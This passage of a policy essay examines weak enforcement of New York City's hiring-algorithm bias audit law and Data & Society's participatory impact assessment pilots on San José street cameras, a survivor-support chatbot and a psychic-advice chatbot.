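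The department had also examined 32 companies with published audits, using lists compiled by the Cornell team and the ACLU, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditors' independence or their data. One company may have several of these problems, and further investigation might clear some of them. Null compliance cannot explain the gap, because these companies had already posted their reports and the department only had to read them properly. DLA Piper notes that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

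The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though such evidence would be hard to find under this law. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a way to look for violations other than through complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say that it may do so. The department said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources, which suggests that a lack of authority was not the main obstacle.

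The agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, the commissioner since early 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff could fix the misdirected calls and careless reviews, but would not by themselves stop an employer from deciding that its tool falls outside the law.

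### Would a better law have worked?

A defender of auditing can reply that New York simply wrote a bad law, and much of the evidence supports that. A government can require audits without letting employers decide whether the law covers them, exempting vendors or going without a public registry. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued for central reporting in a 2022 paper on third-party oversight, and Groves and colleagues cite it in support of a registry run by a regulator. They add that audit systems in finance and environmental regulation rely on standards for auditors and on a body that deals with malpractice. New York had no such standards or body for its bias auditors.

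Wright and colleagues would first extend the law to any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both employers with the same résumé screener would then need an audit. Outsiders still could not tell an employer with no tool from one hiding an audit report, so null compliance would not fully end unless every employer had to declare whether it used a tool.

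Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. An employer could then no longer comply by publishing a ratio of 0.6 and changing nothing. But the employer would have more reason to choose flattering data, and the auditor, who would be best placed to object, would be paid by the employer. Older audit systems have the same problem. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both companies and their third-party auditors.

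So the reply is right about coverage and publication but less convincing about the auditors' dependence on clients and vendors. Supervision and a legal right to data might reduce that dependence, but New York tried neither. Even a perfect bias audit would only compare selection rates and would not address the wider questions of an impact assessment.

Both studies credit the law with some benefits. One auditor compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Another said audits had got clients thinking about responsible AI and had given them a single document on their system. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers ask whether they need these tools. One employer told them it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Not using the software removes the algorithm's bias,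 but nobody knows whether the people who read the applications instead are fairer.

The next large trial of outside auditing will be voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

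## Impact assessment with affected communities: the argument and the trials

Two years before New York City began to enforce its audit law, Emanuel Moss and four colleagues, including Metcalf and Singh, argued for a broader kind of study in Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021). They compared five existing kinds of impact assessment (environmental, fiscal, human rights, data protection and privacy) to learn what an algorithmic version would need to hold anyone accountable for harm.

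They want more than audits because a system can harm people by failing or by working exactly as intended, a problem they call the specification dilemma. Face recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it confuses two people, and it can frighten people away from a protest even if it never makes a mistake. An accuracy test would reveal the mistaken matches but not the effect on protesters.

### What an assessment needs

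Moss and colleagues find ten components in every kind of impact assessment. Two of their examples show how much the arrangement of these components matters. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a study of its role in Myanmar, where violence had driven more than half a million Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh.

| Component | Anadarko's gas wells | Facebook in Myanmar |
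| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of legitimacy | US environmental law | UN principles for business, with no legal duty |
| Actor and forum | Anadarko; the Bureau of Land Management | Facebook; no outside forum with power over it |
| Catalysing event | A proposal to build on federal land | International pressure |
| Time frame | Before the permit | After the violence |
| Public access | The agency published the report | Facebook chose to publish |
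| Public consultation | Anyone could comment | No requirement |
| Method | Fieldwork, and comparison with a smaller project and with none | Documents and about 60 interviews with affected people and others, plus interviews with staff |
| Assessor | A consultancy hired by Anadarko | A consultancy hired by Facebook |
| Impacts | Effects on air, water, soil, wildlife and historic sites | Effects on rights such as security and privacy |
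| Harms and redress | Steps to limit damage; lawsuits over inadequate assessments | Whatever Facebook chose to do |

Both companies paid their own assessors. Anadarko also needed a permit from an agency that could have refused it, although the agency eventually granted it. Facebook decided for itself which findings to act on. By the paper's standard, neither Facebook's arrangement nor a voluntary audit counts as accountability.

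They treat environmental assessment as only a partial success. They cite research on US assessments that overlooked harm to the people living closest to dangerous facilities. These assessments also failed to consider other sites properly, which made places near minority neighbourhoods look like the only workable ones. An agency with the power to refuse a project can still approve it based on a bad assessment.

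A company that assesses itself can also decide what counts as an adequate assessment. Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call this "legal endogeneity", in which companies work out for themselves what compliance with a vague law means and the regulator gives up its part in defining it. New York employers did something similar when they decided that their software fell outside Local Law 144.

The warning about narrow metrics is partly about checklists. Canada requires federal agencies to assess automated decision systems with an electronic questionnaire. Agencies answer questions such as whether the stakes of the decisions are very high, and their answers are converted into a risk score. Critics object that an agency can complete the questionnaire without explaining how the system works.

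### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a companion paper by the same five researchers, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, argues that the "impacts" assessors measure are proxies for harms, and that the parties negotiate these proxies so that somebody can take responsibility for them. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much of a pollutant will enter a river, while the harm is the illness of a child who drinks from it. With hiring software, the impact might be a gap in error rates between men and women, while the harm is losing a job unfairly.

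A proxy can poorly represent what it stands for. The consultants in Myanmar described one effect on the right to security as the risk that Facebook would not identify and remove accounts used to incite violence. Their report mentioned genocide twice, once to highlight Facebook's removal of military officials and once to describe how the company might help victims. It did not mention the refugee crisis. Pressure from the public and the assessment still led Facebook to remove more accounts linked to the military.

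Software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a similar problem. It helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate by predicting whether a child will be referred again or placed in foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that referrals and placements measure what other people and agencies do, not abuse itself. The software can miss a child whose abuse nobody reports, and it can reproduce existing bias in which families the authorities watch. An assessor who checked its predictions against the same records would repeat the mistake.

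This leads to what Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. To know whether an assessment has found all the harms, you need to know what the harms are, which is what the assessment was meant to establish. Their solution is for companies, regulators, independent researchers and affected people to keep revising the list of harms until they agree that it covers enough. That is a good reason to include affected people, who often know most about the harm. It is less clear what should happen when affected people and the company disagree, as they did in the institute's own trials.

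### San José's street cameras

Data & Society launched the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to put these ideas into practice using methods from participatory action research. The lab's three published pilots involved a city, a charity and a company.

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to test whether software could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to detect objects including potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles with people living in them. A city official said the aim was to learn where to send homeless outreach teams, Governing reported. At that stage the software identified lived-in recreational vehicles with about 70% accuracy, but lived-in cars with only 10% to 15%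 accuracy. One of the companies expected these figures to improve with more images.

The city's digital privacy office worked with the lab to let community organisations respond before any wider use of the software. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the lab heard mainly from residents who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations representing homeless people. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They asked whether it was meant for enforcement, public safety or services. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters. More accurate software would not have addressed these concerns, and if the purpose was enforcement, it would have made the residents'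 main fear worse.

The assessment was still under way in 2024 when the Guardian ran a front-page story about the pilot. The reporter, Todd Feathers, called it the country's first automated surveillance of homelessness, and an Oakland campaign group called it dystopian. City staff said they would reassess the project. The city then dropped tents and lived-in vehicles as targets and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

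Young and Kneese credit the article with getting the city to act, even though residents raised many of the same concerns. The timing supports them, but the city might have changed course later without the article, since staff had always meant the residents' comments to inform the pilot's findings. The poor results on lived-in cars may also have made that target easier to give up. The assessment's clearest contribution was to give the city something else to look for.

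Later accounts of the programme do not quite match. *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025), a local television report, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the city was trying to clear from its roads. *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot* (Thorpe, 2025), published the same month, mentioned only potholes, dumping and blocked bike lanes. According to Arias, who works for US Ignite, which supports the pilot, the city has also used surveys, online events and street festivals to ask residents about the list of objects.

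Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors report directly to senior officials, hold sessions in public and brief journalists. City staff told them that a public assessment could have addressed some of the Guardian's concerns. But they acknowledge that assessors often need a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased system, and working with the press can put that cooperation at risk. Their suggestion that leaders will invest in assessments to avoid bad publicity raises another difficulty, because bad publicity is what made the objections in San José hard to ignore. An official who commissions an assessment to keep the public calm may have little reason to act on the findings if there is no outcry.

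### A chatbot for survivors of violence

From November 2023 to February 2024, the lab worked with the Mozilla Foundation and Kwanele, a South African charity now called Gender Rights in Tech. Kwanele supported survivors of gender-based violence one to one over WhatsApp, but it could not help everyone or be available at all hours. It had built Zuzi, a chatbot based on GPT-4, to explain how to get legal help or a protection order.

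Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes a pair of two-hour workshops with 27 people, including eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, six survivors and two police officers. In the first workshop, participants imagined a survivor called "T" who turns to the chatbot Zuzi, and wrote down what T might ask and what could go wrong. Using a fictional person let survivors draw on their experience without having to tell their own stories. In the second workshop, participants tried Zuzi with characters and questions of their own.

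Participants pointed out that an abuser might monitor the phone or notice that someone was using it more. Zuzi told people not to share personal details and then asked for their location. Participants found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, since many survivors have nobody to turn to or depend on the abuser for money. One person said that Zuzi's probing questions felt like a police interrogation. Some doubted that a chatbot was right for this work. Others liked it, and one compared it to an older sister with legal knowledge.

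Kwanele mostly wanted comments that its developers could use to improve the model. It made no formal changes during the assessment, but it committed to modest ones, such as better definitions of abuse and consent, and discussed asking for less location data. Zuzi is now part of the charity's app, as the BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* describes.

The workshops were in English, and the charity invited people from its own community. The lab did not consult rural survivors outside the charity's network or children, although many of the scenarios involved children. These groups might have had different worries, especially about language and internet access.

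### A chatbot for spiritual advice

The third and most commercial partner in a San Francisco pilot was a company, owned by a private equity firm, that connects customers with psychics and life coaches.

Its chatbot, Zenith, offers tarot readings, astrology, relationship advice and help with stress through several personas. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025), the lab held online workshops with 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them media studies students from one class. In the first workshop, the students suggested prompts while a facilitator shared the screen. In the second, they tested the personas themselves, alone or in small groups.

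The students worried that people would come to depend on Zenith and turn to it instead of friends or professionals. They asked who could see their conversations, whether the company might sell them, and what Zenith would do if a user mentioned self-harm or abuse. They also questioned the ethics of a profit-driven system that gives spiritual guidance and uses game-like features to keep people coming back. Even so, they were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger.

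The company treated all this as user testing. It kept refining the personas and planned to let users unlock new ones over time, which would encourage the habit the students had worried about. The product manager said that management had dismissed "common sense guardrails" to get a quick return, but that the researchers' documentation gave staff "leverage in internal discussions". The case report describes no safeguard that the company added as a result. The lab also did not consult the psychics whose work Zenith might replace.

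### How much the pilots can show

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* states in its summary of the three pilots that participants found risks that technical audits alone would miss, such as the criminalisation of homelessness, further trauma for survivors and dependence on a chatbot. The lab did not test this claim by running audits alongside the workshops. An auditor could probably have found some of the problems, since testers can check whether a chatbot understands local slang or responds safely to a message about self-harm without a workshop.

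But testers have to know what to check, and one who had never shared a phone with an abuser might not think to ask whether Zuzi leaves a visible record. The workshops are most convincing as a way to find such questions, some of which an auditor could then turn into tests.

The three pilots also had no comparison group, so they can't show that an assessment changes what developers do. There is better evidence of such an effect for one well-known audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial face analysis products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later compared the products named in that audit with others it had not covered. Metcalf and colleagues report that the named products were significantly less biased.

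### From assessment to engagement

By September 2024 the lab's staff had begun to call their work "impact engagement". Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains that the pilots depended on long relationships with both the developers and the communities, and that the process should not end after one or two workshops. The staff wanted communities to take part over the long term and make decisions about the technology.

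Ordinary office problems made this difficult. Budgets were short, and almost every pilot took far longer than the staff had expected. One product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop. Some of the people they worked with lost their jobs or were hurrying to finish before their contracts ended, and they took their knowledge of the project with them when they left.

The staff also asked whether they might be rubber-stamping harmful systems by taking part. They do not certify that any system is safe, and they developed a template for deciding whether a partnership was too risky. Some partners said the staff's presence made it easier to refuse or slow down a project. But often neither the researchers nor the communities had the final say.

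The lab turned its methods into free materials for government staff, companies and charities. The latest version is Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. Staff first identify community organisations to work with. They then hold a 90-minute introduction to AI, followed by a second session with a short presentation and an hour's discussion of the system. Residents in one of the lab's projects had asked to be taught about AI because they wanted to do more than evaluate a system for the city. The toolkit includes scripts and consent forms in English and Spanish, and tells organisers to plan for interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a payment to the community organisation. At the end, staff write a report, which the toolkit recommends publishing.

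Organisers can use the method at any point from the first idea to a public crisis, but are advised to start as early as possible. It is designed for organisations without large technical teams, and it collects what people expect, fear and want instead of quantifying the changes a system causes. This is a large departure from the 2021 papers, which usually treated an impact as a measurable difference from a world without the system. The new approach makes the method affordable for a small city department, but somebody else has to find out later whether the predicted harms occurred.

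Data & Society says its materials can reach more than 900 governments and public agencies through the coalition. That figure measures potential circulation and does not show how many agencies have run an assessment or changed a system because of one. The institute has since built on the lab's work through AI Civics, which Young directs. The programme began in 2026 with a partnership with the Digital Public Library of America.

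### Two views of company power

The AI Now Institute proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies in 2018, but later argued that both audits and impact assessments can entrench the tech industry's power. Both require a company to follow a process, such as documenting or testing a product, and a rich company can absorb the cost. Companies have also helped shape the process; Microsoft, for example, published its own impact assessment template. The work of holding companies to account falls mostly on people with few resources, while governments put off firm limits on what companies may do. AI Now prefers inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company has breached a clearly defined standard.

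The pilots partly answer AI Now's argument. AI Now cites the criticism that such methods stop people from asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly, but participants in San José and South Africa asked very similar questions. The San Francisco pilot, however, fits AI Now's argument closely, since the company got free user testing and kept its plans. Young and Kneese concede that assessments cannot by themselves guarantee redress or stop a system from going into use, so they propose combining them with journalism, public records and protection for whistleblowers. The lab adds in its summary that findings have influence when there is outside pressure such as news coverage or a policy mandate. This might not satisfy AI Now, which also worries that assessments draw attention away from stricter rules.

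The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, is more hopeful, although he also expects companies to bend the process. Regulators need developers' cooperation because only developers have much of the necessary information, but developers' wish to avoid liability and make money will work against it. Selbst doubts that assessments will make companies consider social effects early, at least in the near term. But he thinks the assessments can produce documents that lawmakers can learn from, even if compliance is incomplete, and that over time they may help make the industry more willing to answer for its products.

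Metcalf and colleagues partly agree. They write that self-study is "certainly preferable to no study" but lacks the outside pressure accountability often needs. Zenith's product manager gives some support to both positions. The documentation helped staff who were already worried, but it did not change the company's priorities. Lawmakers can learn from such records, as Selbst hopes, only if somebody publishes them. Data & Society did so here, but its case report does not name the company.
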